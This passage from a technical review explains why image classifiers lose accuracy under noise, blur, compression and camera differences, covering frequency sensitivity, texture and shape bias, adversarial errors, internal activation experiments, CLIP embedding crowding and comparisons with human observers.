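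Networks with layer normalisation need other methods. In *Adapting Without Gradients* (2026), the standard versions of two popular methods, Tent and EATA, had no effect on four such networks because they adjust batch-normalisation settings, which those networks lack. Adjusting the layer-normalisation settings can work. *Mint* (2025) did this in the image half of a vision-language model and reached 71.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted 32×32-pixel images in ten classes. Adjusting other parts of the network gave 63% to 64%. Niu and colleagues warn that adaptation can also collapse, leaving the network to assign every image to one class.

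### Layers that skip pixels

ResNet-50 reduces a 224×224 picture to a 7×7 grid in steps, mostly by keeping only every second position. After the first such step, the grid can hold only patterns that repeat every four original pixels or more. Finer patterns turn into coarser ones, an effect called aliasing. For example, stripes at 0.45 cycles per pixel advance 0.9 of a cycle between kept positions. This leaves the same values as stripes that repeat every 20 original pixels, so later layers receive the same input for both.

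In the extreme case, the values alternate between +5 and −5. Keeping every second value leaves all +5 or all −5, and moving the picture by one pixel switches between them. Smoothing with the weights (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) before dropping every second value removes this pattern and reduces the contrast of stripes at 0.45 cycles per pixel to about 2% of its original value. But it also halves the contrast of patterns at 0.25 cycles per pixel, which the thinned grid could have represented.

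Schneider and colleagues found that the statistics of ResNet-50's activations shifted most in early and late layers that skip positions. Aliasing would produce this pattern, but these layers also differ from the others in other ways. Comparing the same network with and without smoothing would test more directly whether aliasing is the cause.

### From layer to layer

Each layer can enlarge or shrink the change it receives. If 20 layers each enlarge the change by 10%, it ends up 6.7 times as large. If each shrinks it by 10%, 12% of it remains. *Suppress and Diversify* reports that in a ResNet-18 exposed to Gaussian noise or fog, the share of stable filter outputs falls with depth.

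The same researchers tested whether the first layer contributes to this. They ranked its filters by how much their output changed under corruption, relative to the change in the image. They then kept either the more stable or the less stable half, set the other half to zero, and trained a new final layer on clean images. The version with the more stable filters lost less accuracy across 15 corruption types.

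Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) argue in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* that some first-layer filters "fire erratically" on fine detail and disturb every layer after them. During training, they therefore penalised differences between neighbouring activations in the first layer. On 100 ImageNet classes, this lowered the average error on corrupted images from 40.9% to 35.9%, but raised the error on clean images from 11.8% to 14.8%. It also reduced accuracy under fog and contrast changes. Smoother activations protect against noise and blur but lose detail that the network was using.

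### Why the answer often stays the same

Many changes never reach the output. A neuron whose sum is −60 on the clean image still outputs zero in about 99% of draws when noise varies that sum with a standard deviation of 24.5. Some layers pass on only the largest activation in each neighbourhood, so changes to the others have no effect unless one of them becomes the largest.

The changes that reach the embedding h still have to alter the ranking of the class scores. The final layer gives class A the score w_A · h + b_A, and its lead over class B is the decision margin:

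m = (w_A − w_B) · h + (b_A − b_B)

If corruption moves the embedding by Δh, the margin changes by (w_A − w_B) · Δh. The label flips only if this change is negative and larger in magnitude than m. Movement at right angles to w_A − w_B does not change the margin. ResNet-50's embedding has 2,048 numbers, but its 1,000 class scores have only 999 independent differences, so the embedding can move in at least 1,049 independent directions without changing the label or the confidence.

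The margin also explains why the same noise changes the label of one image and not another. Suppose noise varies the margin of "water bottle" over "bubble" with a standard deviation of 0.5. About one noisy copy in 700 gets the wrong label if the clean image's margin is 1.5, compared with about one in three if it is 0.2.

### Which frequencies a network relies on

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added a single wave pattern of fixed strength to each picture and measured networks' error rate for each wave frequency and direction. Networks with ordinary training were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, some waves with a root mean square of about 18 brightness levels cut accuracy to less than 30%. At about 27 levels, some cut it to less than 10%, although the objects remained recognisable.

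Networks are vulnerable to changes in fine detail partly because fine detail helps them predict labels. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on pictures that kept only the highest frequencies. The networks still reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet, using patterns that people can barely see. Networks also exceeded 30% on pictures that kept only the lowest frequencies and looked like blobs of colour. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, even one that sensor noise would destroy.

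Training can change which frequencies a network uses. The next table gives Yin and colleagues' results for ResNet-50, averaged over five severities. The low-pass network received only frequencies below about 0.1 cycles per pixel, while the high-pass network received all but the very lowest frequencies. AutoAugment is an automatically chosen mixture of image transformations. Yin and colleagues removed brightness and contrast changes from it because the benchmark tests them.

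| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary | Noise in training | Low-pass | High-pass | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 75.0 | 77.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 49.0 | 39.8 | 58.0 |
| Defocus blur | 50.2 | 52.9 | 58.0 | 44.1 | 54.1 |
| JPEG | 66.3 | 70.0 | 56.9 | 63.9 | 68.9 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 49.1 | 56.6 |

Networks trained with noise gained 25 points under Gaussian noise but lost 10 under fog and 9 under reduced contrast. Fog and contrast mainly change low frequencies, so they can harm a network more if it depends more on coarse patterns. The low-pass and high-pass networks show the same trade-off in opposite directions. AutoAugment improved every row, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

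Frequency also fails to explain some of the results. JPEG removes mostly fine detail, yet the low-pass network was less accurate than the ordinary one on JPEG images, and the gap was larger than on clean images. When Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog, accuracy under the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Fog has a spatial structure that random noise lacks, even when both have the same strength at every frequency.

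A network trained on noisy images can still fail when such images are lightly compressed. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained InceptionV3, a convolutional network, with Gaussian noise and tested it on the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. It scored 57% when they added the noise directly but 10% on the benchmark's own lightly compressed files, although people can hardly see the difference. Averaged over the five noise severities, compression lowered its score by about 27 points, compared with about 4 for an InceptionV3 trained without noise.

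The frequencies that most affect a network also vary with its training dataset. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, calculated how strongly each frequency in the input affects a network's training error. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were most sensitive to high frequencies, those trained on photographs of house numbers to low ones, and ImageNet networks to a wide range with a peak in the middle. In their experiments on 25 ImageNet classes, noise training lowered accuracy under defocus blur from 59% to 39%, whereas Yin and colleagues saw a small gain. The two groups used different noise strengths and amounts of data.

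High frequencies are at most part of the cause. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training. Versions that could use some high-frequency detail tended to do better on corrupted images, up to a point where the gains stopped or reversed. Across the whole set, a preference for low frequencies did not correlate meaningfully with robustness to corruption.

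### Texture and shape

A related explanation is that networks recognise objects by texture, such as fur or scales, while people rely on shape. Noise and blur damage texture first, so this would explain much of the gap between networks and people. A 2019 experiment by Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularised the idea. They combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the shape of a bear with the surface of a clock. People chose the shape in 96% of the cases where they named either object. An ordinary ResNet-50 did so in 21%, as Gavrikov and Keuper report. Training on pictures repainted in the style of various artworks made networks favour shape and become more robust. Current papers such as *ODF-Net* (2026), which proposes a network for degraded images, still cite this explanation.

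That training increased both the variety of the pictures and the networks' preference for shape. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated these two changes in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They trained networks on edge maps, which keep outlines and remove texture. These networks favoured shape even more than those trained on repainted pictures, but they were not consistently more robust. The most robust networks had trained on repainted edges blended with the original photographs, and these favoured shape much less. Variety in the training pictures therefore seems to have produced the robustness, with the preference for shape as a by-product. Consistent with this, a preference for shape did not predict robustness to corruption across Gavrikov and Keuper's 48 networks.

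Mummadi and colleagues also took a network trained on ordinary photographs and used corrupted pictures to adjust only the scale and shift constants of its normalisation layers. This improved its robustness considerably. The network already contained features that survive corruption but gave them little weight. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) similarly distinguishes the shape information that a network represents from the shape information that affects its answer.

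Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, question the original experiment. Its texture filled the background as well as the object, which gave networks more evidence for texture than for shape. The borrowed textures also carried colour and fragments of outline, and people answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time. When they smoothed away texture but kept edges, an ordinary ResNet-50 retained 80% of its accuracy. When they cut the picture into a 6×6 grid and shuffled the pieces, it retained 28%, compared with 76% for people. They conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts. With a newer training recipe, the same architecture retained 62% on the shuffled pictures.

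Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this test also has weaknesses, because smoothing leaves some texture behind and shuffling creates artificial edges between the pieces. But its result fits the single-neuron calculation at least as well as the texture explanation does. Filters that detect the edges of small parts also compare neighbouring pixels, so noise activates them and blur suppresses them whether the network uses their output to recognise shape or texture.

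### Random noise and adversarial perturbations

Random noise pushes a neuron's sum up through some inputs and down through others, so most of it cancels. An attacker can make every push count. If each input may change by at most ε, the worst case for a linear unit matches the sign of each change to its weight and moves the sum by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If every input to a unit changes by ε, the unit's weighted sum moves most when the sign of each change matches the sign of its weight. The sum then moves by ε‖w‖₁, whereas random signs typically move it by only ε‖w‖₂. When all n weights have the same size, the ratio between these two shifts is √n. A 224×224 colour picture has 150,528 inputs, so the worst case can be about 388 times stronger than random noise of the same size per pixel. Unequal weights reduce the ratio. For example, it is 10 for a unit with only 100 non-zero weights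 of equal size.

Ford and colleagues used the same geometry to connect the two kinds of failure. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at distance d from an image. If noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ, then

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. With σ = 0.1 (on a brightness scale of 0 to 1) and 1% errors, d is 0.23. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 inputs, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 away from the original. An error rate of just 1% thus implies that a wrong answer lies 24 times closer than the noise itself.

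Real boundaries are not flat, so for each test image Ford and colleagues measured the noise level that caused 1% errors and then searched for the nearest adversarial error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the results were close to the formula's predictions. They concluded that ordinary errors in noise are enough to explain nearby adversarial errors, without a strangely shaped boundary. The formula is approximate, however. For one photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A search that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

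If errors on adversarial images and errors on corrupted images are linked, training against one should help with the other, and to some extent it does. In Yin and colleagues' tests, adversarial training, which uses perturbed pictures as training examples, raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under shot noise from 68% to 83%. But it lowered accuracy under fog from 90% to 73%, so the link does not extend to every corruption.

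Later work supports the connection with noise but also shows how ordinary and adversarial errors differ. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used an artificial task with a known class boundary and practically unlimited training data. The remaining ordinary errors lay close to that boundary, on pictures that people also found harder. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Allowing only perturbations that produced valid pictures for the task removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect.

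Adversarial perturbations also differ from Gaussian noise in their frequency content. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that the perturbations concentrate on whichever frequencies the target network is most sensitive to. This happens because common attacks calculate which pixel changes would increase the network's error fastest. Yin and colleagues advise against relying on JPEG compression as a defence because, although it removes some high-frequency perturbations, an attacker can search for errors at lower frequencies instead.

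## Activation changes measured inside trained networks

Many of the activation changes that noise or blur causes don't affect the label. Researchers can find the ones that do by undoing a change and checking whether the network recovers. Borkar and Karam (2017) did this with single filters in *DeepCorrect*. They ran clean and degraded versions of the same picture through a network, copied one filter's output from the clean run into the degraded run, and then ran the later layers on the result.

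### Swapping in clean activations

Borkar and Karam tested AlexNet and ResNet18, an 18-layer relative of ResNet-50, both trained on clean ImageNet pictures. They applied Gaussian blur with standard deviations of 1 to 6 pixels, or Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 10 to 100 brightness levels. Averaged over these strengths, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.9% to about 23% under blur and 24% under noise. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 69.1% to 38.4% under blur and 32.6% under noise.

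They then ranked the filters as follows:

1. Measure the network's accuracy p on 5,000 degraded pictures, five from each class.
2. Take filter j in layer i and replace its output for every degraded picture with its output for the clean version. Leave all other filters in that layer alone.
3. Measure the accuracy again and call it p(i, j).
4. Compute the filter's correction priority, τ(i, j) = p(i, j) − p.
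5. Undo the swap, repeat with the next filter, and sort the filters by τ.

A swap is an experiment, so if it raises accuracy, the change in that filter's output helped to cause the errors. But the size of the gain does not reliably measure the filter's share of the errors. If two filters carry the same information, restoring either one may be enough, and if the next layer depends on both, restoring only one may not help.

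Restoring the top-ranked half of the filters in any one layer of AlexNet recovered much of the lost accuracy. This alone is weak evidence that the damage is concentrated in those filters. AlexNet is a simple chain of layers, so restoring a whole layer necessarily brings back the clean result, and restoring a random half would probably recover some accuracy too.

In a second experiment, Borkar and Karam froze the network and attached small trainable blocks to some of its filters. The blocks learned to correct the filters' outputs on degraded images. Correcting the most sensitive half of a layer's filters gave better accuracy than correcting the least sensitive three quarters.

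The ranking also fits what the filters compute. In AlexNet's first layer, the filters most sensitive to blur were mainly edge detectors, most of which ignore colour. Those most sensitive to noise were a mix of edge detectors and filters that respond to blobs of particular colours.

With correction blocks in all five convolutional layers, AlexNet reached 50.7% accuracy under blur and 50.9% under noise. Retraining the whole network on degraded and clean pictures gave 46.0% and 48.9%, and required adjusting 61 million parameters instead of 2.8 million. Cleaning noisy pictures first with a standard noise-removal program, which has to know the noise level, worked almost as well as the correction blocks, bringing the unmodified AlexNet to 50.3%. A deblurring program did not help, leaving accuracy on blurred pictures at 21.9%.

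In *Improving Image Classification Robustness through Selective CNN-Filters Fine-Tuning*, Bianchi, Vendra and colleagues (2019) ranked filters by how much their activation maps changed between a clean picture and its degraded copy, because testing every filter separately is slow. They measured the change with the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one map into the other if activations were piles of earth. For each picture, they gave ten points to the filter whose map changed most, nine to the next, and so on. They then retrained the top quarter, the bottom quarter, or all of the filters in the chosen layers.

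The experiments used two small networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Under moderate degradation, and with few degraded pictures to train on, retraining only the top quarter of the ranked filters worked best. Retraining all filters worked better when there were more pictures, and usually when the degradation was severe. Under the mildest degradation there was almost nothing to recover. The ranking ignores the effect on the answer and is only a stand-in for τ, but retraining the top quarter worked better than retraining the bottom quarter, which suggests that the ranking is useful.

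Blur and noise mostly affected the same filters. In the first layer, the quarter of filters most affected by blur and the quarter most affected by noise shared 6 of 8 filters in one network and 19 of 24 in the other, compared with about 2 and 6 expected by chance. Bianchi and colleagues suggested that retraining on one kind of damage might therefore protect against the other, but they did not test this.

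### Tuning a vision transformer on blur or noise

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this in a different kind of network, the vision transformer, in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, a step called attention updates each token with information from the others. An extra token, the class token, collects the information the final layer uses to compute the answer.

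The researchers tuned copies of one such network, ViT-B/16, each on 10,000 pictures with a single strength of either blur or noise. Tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3%. It made almost no difference on noisy pictures, and tuning on noise made almost no difference on blurred ones. Two kinds of damage can therefore require different remedies even if they disturb many of the same filters, as they did in Bianchi and colleagues' much smaller networks.

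To compare the tuned networks with the original internally, Gao and colleagues applied the final classification layer to the class token after each layer, which gives a prediction at every layer. Among degraded images for which the correct class ranked first at some layer, it reached first place at an earlier layer in the tuned networks than in the original. The difference was larger for blur than for noise.

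They also measured how widely each token spreads its attention, using the entropy

H = −(a₁ log a₁ + a₂ log a₂ + … + aₙ log aₙ)

where the a's are the shares of attention that a token gives to each of the n tokens. H is 0 if all the attention goes to one token and largest if every token gets an equal share. Degraded pictures produced more concentrated attention than clean ones in the first layers and more diffuse attention later. Tuning on blur made this difference smaller, while tuning on noise changed the later layers little.

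The third measurement used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Gao and colleagues measured how similar each patch's features were before and after blurring. The distribution of similarities was almost the same in the tuned network as in the original, so tuning improved accuracy without bringing the features of blurred patches noticeably closer to those of clean ones. This fits Mummadi and colleagues' finding that ordinary training already produces features that survive corruption but gives them little weight. However, the classifier reads the class token, so comparing patches could miss a change there.

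Gao and colleagues measured differences between tuned and untuned networks but did not reverse any of them to see whether the gain in accuracy would disappear, so the cause of the gain remains unknown.

### Damage spread over many tokens

Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, applied the swap experiment to models that answer questions about pictures. In these models, an image encoder produces a sequence of tokens, and a language model takes all of them as input along with the question. They tested three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on 765 multiple-choice questions, using the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at their highest severity.

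Replacing the full output of an encoder layer with its clean version restored the clean result exactly, as expected. Replacing only part of the output recovered much less. For images with Gaussian noise, the researchers restored a random part of the encoder's final activations in one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. To recover half of the lost accuracy, they had to restore about a third of the patches, or 60% of the numbers in every token. Restoring the strongest or most variable activations first did not reveal a small group responsible for most of the loss.

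This result conflicts less than it seems to with the earlier finding that some filters matter much more than others. Borkar and Karam also had to restore about half of a layer, and they chose filters by how much accuracy each one recovered. Piórczyński and colleagues chose by properties of the clean activations, which could miss a small but decisive group.

They also examined how the damage varies. Let δ(i, t) be the difference between the degraded and the clean activations of token t in picture i. It splits into four parts:

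δ(i, t) = μ + (μₜ − μ) + (mᵢ − μ) + r(i, t)

Here μ is the average shift over all pictures and tokens, μₜ is the average at position t, and mᵢ is the average within picture i. The remainder r is the part that still varies from token to token. In every layer they examined, r made up the large majority of the total squared shift, so no single correction could remove most of the shift.

Averaging the tokens of each picture into one embedding reverses the result. Most of the token-to-token variation cancels out, and the common shift μ becomes the largest part in almost every layer. Corruption therefore pushes the embeddings of different pictures in roughly the same direction.

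A shift shared across images is easy to correct. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise five types of scene from the averaged embeddings. Its accuracy fell from 94.5% on clean pictures to 57.6% on corrupted ones, and rose to 84.0% after they reset the mean and spread of each number in the embeddings to its clean value. Applying the same adjustment to the individual tokens recovered almost none of the accuracy lost on the questions. The researchers defined the scene types by grouping the clean embeddings themselves, which inflates the classifier's scores, and recognising a type of scene probably takes less detail than answering a question about it. Even so, the experiment shows that an adjustment can restore much of a classifier's accuracy while barely improving the model's answers.

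### Embeddings that grow alike

A common shift also makes the embeddings of different pictures more similar to each other. The researchers behind *Mint* measured this in CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". To measure how far apart the classes lie, the researchers computed the between-class variance,

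V(between) = (1/C) · Σ ‖z̄_c − z̄‖²

where C is the number of classes, z̄_c the average embedding of class c, and z̄ the average of all embeddings. The within-class variance is the average squared distance between a picture's embedding and the average of its own class. Both variances fell as corruption became more severe. Across 76 conditions (15 corruptions of CIFAR-100 at five severities, plus the clean pictures), the correlation with accuracy was 0.98 for the between-class variance and 0.86 for the within-class variance.

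*Mint* explains the fall with a simplified model of an embedding that has four components. One identifies the class, and another describes unrelated content such as the background. Corruption adds a shift common to all pictures and random noise that differs between them. CLIP rescales every embedding to length 1, so if corruption adds to one component, the others must shrink. For two classes, the model gives

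V(between) = M / (M + R + s²(D + N))

V(within) = (R + s²N) / (M + R + s²(D + N))

where s is the severity and M, R, D and N are the squared sizes of the class, content, common-shift and noise components. For example, take M = 4, R = 12, D = 12 and N = 4. The between-class variance is 0.25 on clean pictures, 0.125 at s = 1 and 0.05 at s = 2. The within-class variance falls from 0.75 to 0.5 and then to 0.35. Without the common shift (D = 0), the within-class variance would rise to 0.875 at s = 2. Its observed fall therefore points to a substantial common shift in CLIP, like the one that Piórczyński and colleagues measured directly in other models.

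The correlation of 0.98 doesn't prove that crowded embeddings cause the errors, because corruption severity affects both, and the 76 conditions are mostly different strengths of the same 15 corruptions. *Mint*'s adaptation method provides some further evidence that they do. It adjusts CLIP to increase the between-class variance, using CLIP's own predictions as labels, and accuracy improves. But the adjustment can also change other properties of the embeddings.

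*Uniformity First* (Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami, 2025) found the same crowding with a measure that requires no labels. The measure is the average of exp(−‖z₁ − z₂‖²) over pairs of embeddings, which is 1 if all embeddings are identical and lower if they are spread out. The next table shows the results for a version of CLIP, with corruptions at the highest severity. ImageNet-A is a test set of difficult photographs, and ImageNet-R is a test set of artistic renditions.

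| Pictures | Accuracy (%) | Crowding |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 67.0 | 0.513 |
| ImageNet-R | 74.4 | 0.500 |
| ImageNet-A | 32.9 | 0.538 |
| 15 corruptions, average | 23.1 | 0.715 |
| Gaussian noise | 6.0 | 0.855 |

If all pairs were equally far apart, these values would correspond to a cosine similarity of about 0.67 between two ordinary ImageNet pictures and 0.92 between two noisy ones. CLIP was half as accurate on ImageNet-A as on ImageNet, yet its embeddings were hardly closer together, so a network can fail on difficult pictures without the crowding that accompanies corruption.

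Adachi and colleagues also tried to identify the corruption by comparing each picture's CLIP embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo corrupted by fog". The best match was correct for 23.5% of pictures, compared with about 7% by chance. They concluded that CLIP cannot recognise most types of corruption. The test supports only the narrower conclusion that a picture's embedding is usually not closest to the phrase naming its corruption. A classifier trained on the picture embeddings can detect much subtler processing.

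### Processing and camera traces in embeddings

*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 image encoders for traces of how images were captured and processed. Of the encoders, 24 were trained on pictures with captions, as CLIP was, 11 on pictures with class labels, and 12 on pictures without labels. The last group, called self-supervised, learned largely by treating altered views of the same picture as equivalent.

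The researchers saved every ImageNet training picture with one of six JPEG settings, chosen at random. The settings combined quality 75, 85 or 95 with full or reduced colour resolution, and people rarely notice a difference within this range. The researchers then trained a linear classifier, which computes only weighted sums, to predict the setting from a frozen encoder's embedding of the picture. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. Accuracy exceeded 80% for the best caption-trained encoders, both in this test and in predicting how much the researchers had sharpened or resized a picture. Self-supervised encoders generally retained the least information about processing.

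Random assignment makes a picture's JPEG setting unrelated to its content, so the classifier can succeed only if compression itself leaves a trace in the embedding. The experiment does not establish that this trace affects any of the network's answers.

Cameras are harder to study because people use different cameras for different subjects. A classifier could guess from the bird in a photograph that the camera had a long lens, without detecting any trace the camera left in the image. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with their camera data and used different photographers' pictures for training and testing. They then hid the central 95% of each picture, which leaves a frame about three pixels wide in a 224×224-pixel input. This prevented the encoders from recognising ImageNet objects. In a corrected version of the paper, the researchers crop all pictures the same way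 before masking them, so that cropping cannot remove part of the visible frame.

From this frame, a classifier could identify which of nine manufacturers made the camera more than 20% of the time with every caption-trained encoder, and more than 30% of the time with some. Guessing would be right 11% of the time. No self-supervised encoder passed 30%. Accuracy was higher without the mask, so the subject of a picture helps to identify the camera. The masked result is better evidence of a camera trace, although photographers were free to choose their cameras, and colours at the edge of a picture may still hint at the kind of scene.

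### Why the pairing of trace and label matters

Ramos and colleagues classified pictures by their nearest neighbours to test whether a trace can change an answer. This method compares a test picture's embedding with those of stored, labelled pictures and chooses the label by a vote among the closest ones (ten for ImageNet). They used five setups that differed only in how the stored pictures were processed.

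| Setup | Stored pictures of the correct class | Stored pictures of other classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-same | processed like the test picture | processed like the test picture | baseline |
| All-diff | processed differently | processed differently | usually slightly below baseline |
| Uniform | random setting | random setting | usually slightly below baseline |
| Pos-same | processed like the test picture | processed differently | above baseline for sensitive encoders |
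| Neg-same | processed differently | processed like the test picture | below baseline for sensitive encoders |

JPEG settings had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. Encoders trained on captions were the most sensitive, followed by some trained on class labels, mainly ConvNeXt models. Self-supervised encoders were the least affected.

All-diff is the usual robustness test, in which training and test pictures have had different processing. A simple calculation explains why it costs so little here. Suppose processing adds the same vector v to the embedding of every stored picture. If q is the embedding of the test picture and z that of a stored picture before processing, their similarity becomes

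q · (z + v) = q · z + q · v

The last term is the same for every stored picture, so their order does not change. The same reasoning covers all-same.

In neg-same, the test picture shares its trace with the stored pictures of the wrong classes but not with those of the correct class, which makes the wrong pictures more similar to it. If the best correct match has a similarity of 0.80 and the best wrong match 0.76, a shared trace that adds 0.05 raises the wrong match to 0.81, above the correct one. In all-same both would gain 0.05, and in all-diff neither would. Under uniform assignment, both the correct class and the other classes include pictures with the matching trace, so neither has a systematic advantage.

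Real embeddings are less regular, because encoders rescale them and a trace can vary with the image's subject. The calculation also leaves out lost information. JPEG at quality 75 or above removes little that a network needs, but the strongest noise and blur in ImageNet-C hide detail that reordering the neighbours could not recover. The small loss from all-diff therefore applies only to mild processing.

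Only the processing differs between the setups, so it must cause the differences in accuracy. But to produce pos-same and neg-same, the researchers had to build a separate stored collection for each test picture, using its correct label. These setups show that a trace can override the subject of a picture, but not how often this happens in practice.

Ramos and colleagues ran a retrieval test with real cameras, which comes closer to ordinary use. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They then used one photograph as the query and searched a collection for its partner. The rest of the collection came from the query's type of camera in one condition and from the partner's type in the other.

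Every encoder found the partner more often in the second condition. One encoder was almost perfect in that condition but fell below 85% when the other pictures came from the same type of camera as the query. For a smartphone query, an unrelated smartphone picture could therefore rank above a picture of the same scene taken with another type of camera. Differences in subject cannot explain this result, because the photographs were paired. It is still unclear which camera feature is responsible, since smartphones and older cameras differ in their lenses, sensors and software.

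### How training creates the sensitivity

Ramos and colleagues could not determine why encoders keep these traces. One likely reason is that the traces help predict the label in the training pictures. If classes A and B have the same mixture of JPEG settings in the training data, the traces do not help the network tell them apart. If most pictures of A have one setting and most pictures of B have another, the traces do help, and training reinforces their use. They then point to the wrong class when a picture of A has the setting typical of B.

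Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Invisible Shortcuts*. They first looked for such pairings in existing data using Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The association between class and JPEG settings was 0.047 in the usual ImageNet collection and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, a larger version with more classes. Networks trained on ImageNet-21k were more sensitive to processing, but this comparison is only suggestive because the two collections also differ in size and content.

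In their main experiment, they created the association artificially by randomly assigning each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings. They applied the class's setting to a chosen percentage of its training pictures and a random setting to the rest, then trained a new ResNet-50 at each percentage. As the association grew stronger, the JPEG setting became easier to predict from the network's embeddings, and processing interfered more with recognition. Accuracy rose on test pictures with the same pairing of class and setting, but fell on the original test pictures once the association was strong.

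The researchers assigned the settings themselves, so the association must have caused the change. Validation pictures from the same source as the training pictures will contain the same misleading clue, so the validation score will count answers that rely on it as correct recognition.

Networks trained with a strong association retained more information not only about JPEG compression but also about resizing and the camera's manufacturer and aperture, which the researchers had not tied to the classes. The networks seem to have learned to use fine pixel patterns in general.

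The traces appear early in a network. In ResNet-50, which has five main blocks, a classifier could predict the JPEG setting well from the output of the second block and better from the third. In the deeper blocks, this information declined when the network was trained on ordinary ImageNet, but kept increasing when the JPEG setting was strongly associated with the label in the training data. Training therefore teaches the deeper blocks to remove part of the trace unless it helps to predict the label.

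The pattern is similar for cameras. In about 40 million captioned web pictures with camera data, photographs of football typically had longer focal lengths than those of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues drew three subsets of 6.4 million pictures, with associations of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396 between topic and camera settings, and trained a caption-matching network on each. Camera type harmed retrieval most in the network trained on the subset with the strongest association. This is weaker evidence than the JPEG experiment, because selecting pictures by topic and camera also changes which pictures the network is trained on.

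Altering the training pictures reduces this sensitivity. Ramos and colleagues had already found that randomly changing colours, converting pictures to grey and blurring them weakened the traces in a caption-trained encoder. Stojnić and colleagues tried the same alterations on a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. They also added a linear layer after training that hides the JPEG setting from a classifier while keeping the embedding close to the original. The next table gives the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier on unaltered pictures. The JPEG and resizing columns give the accuracy gap between pos-same and neg-same, and the camera column gives the gap between the two retrieval conditions.

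| Method | Accuracy (%) | JPEG gap | Resizing gap | Camera gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Altered training pictures | 77.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Added layer | 77.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 76.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Even in the untreated network, the JPEG gap between the most helpful and the most harmful pairing is only 2.7 points. Both methods shrink most of the gaps by half or more and lower accuracy by about one point. The added layer learned only from JPEG settings, yet it also reduced the effects of resizing and camera type.

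Training on the altered pictures made ResNet-50 less sensitive to processing traces and raised its accuracy on a test set of sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. On the heavily degraded pictures in ImageNet-C, its accuracy rose only from 44.2% to 45.0%, so reliance on these traces probably accounts for only a small part of the accuracy that such a network loses to strong noise and blur.

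## Human and network judgement compared on the same degraded images

Hendrycks and Dietterich assumed that the corruptions in ImageNet-C do not confuse people. Researchers test such assumptions by showing people and networks the same degraded images and comparing their answers. The main difficulty is giving both the same task.

### How the experiments work

An ImageNet network chooses among 1,000 classes, including over a hundred dog breeds, while most people would say "dog". Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, therefore grouped ImageNet classes into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, cat, car and bottle. They used WordNet, a database that files words under broader ones. To get a network's answer, they added up its scores for the classes in each category and took the highest total. If a network gives 20% to one dog breed,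 15% to another and 25% to a kind of cat, its answer is "dog", with 35%.

A human observer sees the picture for 200 milliseconds. A noise pattern then covers the screen for another 200 milliseconds, and the observer clicks on one of the 16 categories. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Ordinary image networks pass information through their layers once, in one direction, while the brain also sends signals back from later areas to earlier ones. The experiment uses the short display and the noise pattern to limit this feedback, so it compares networks with people's first impressions.

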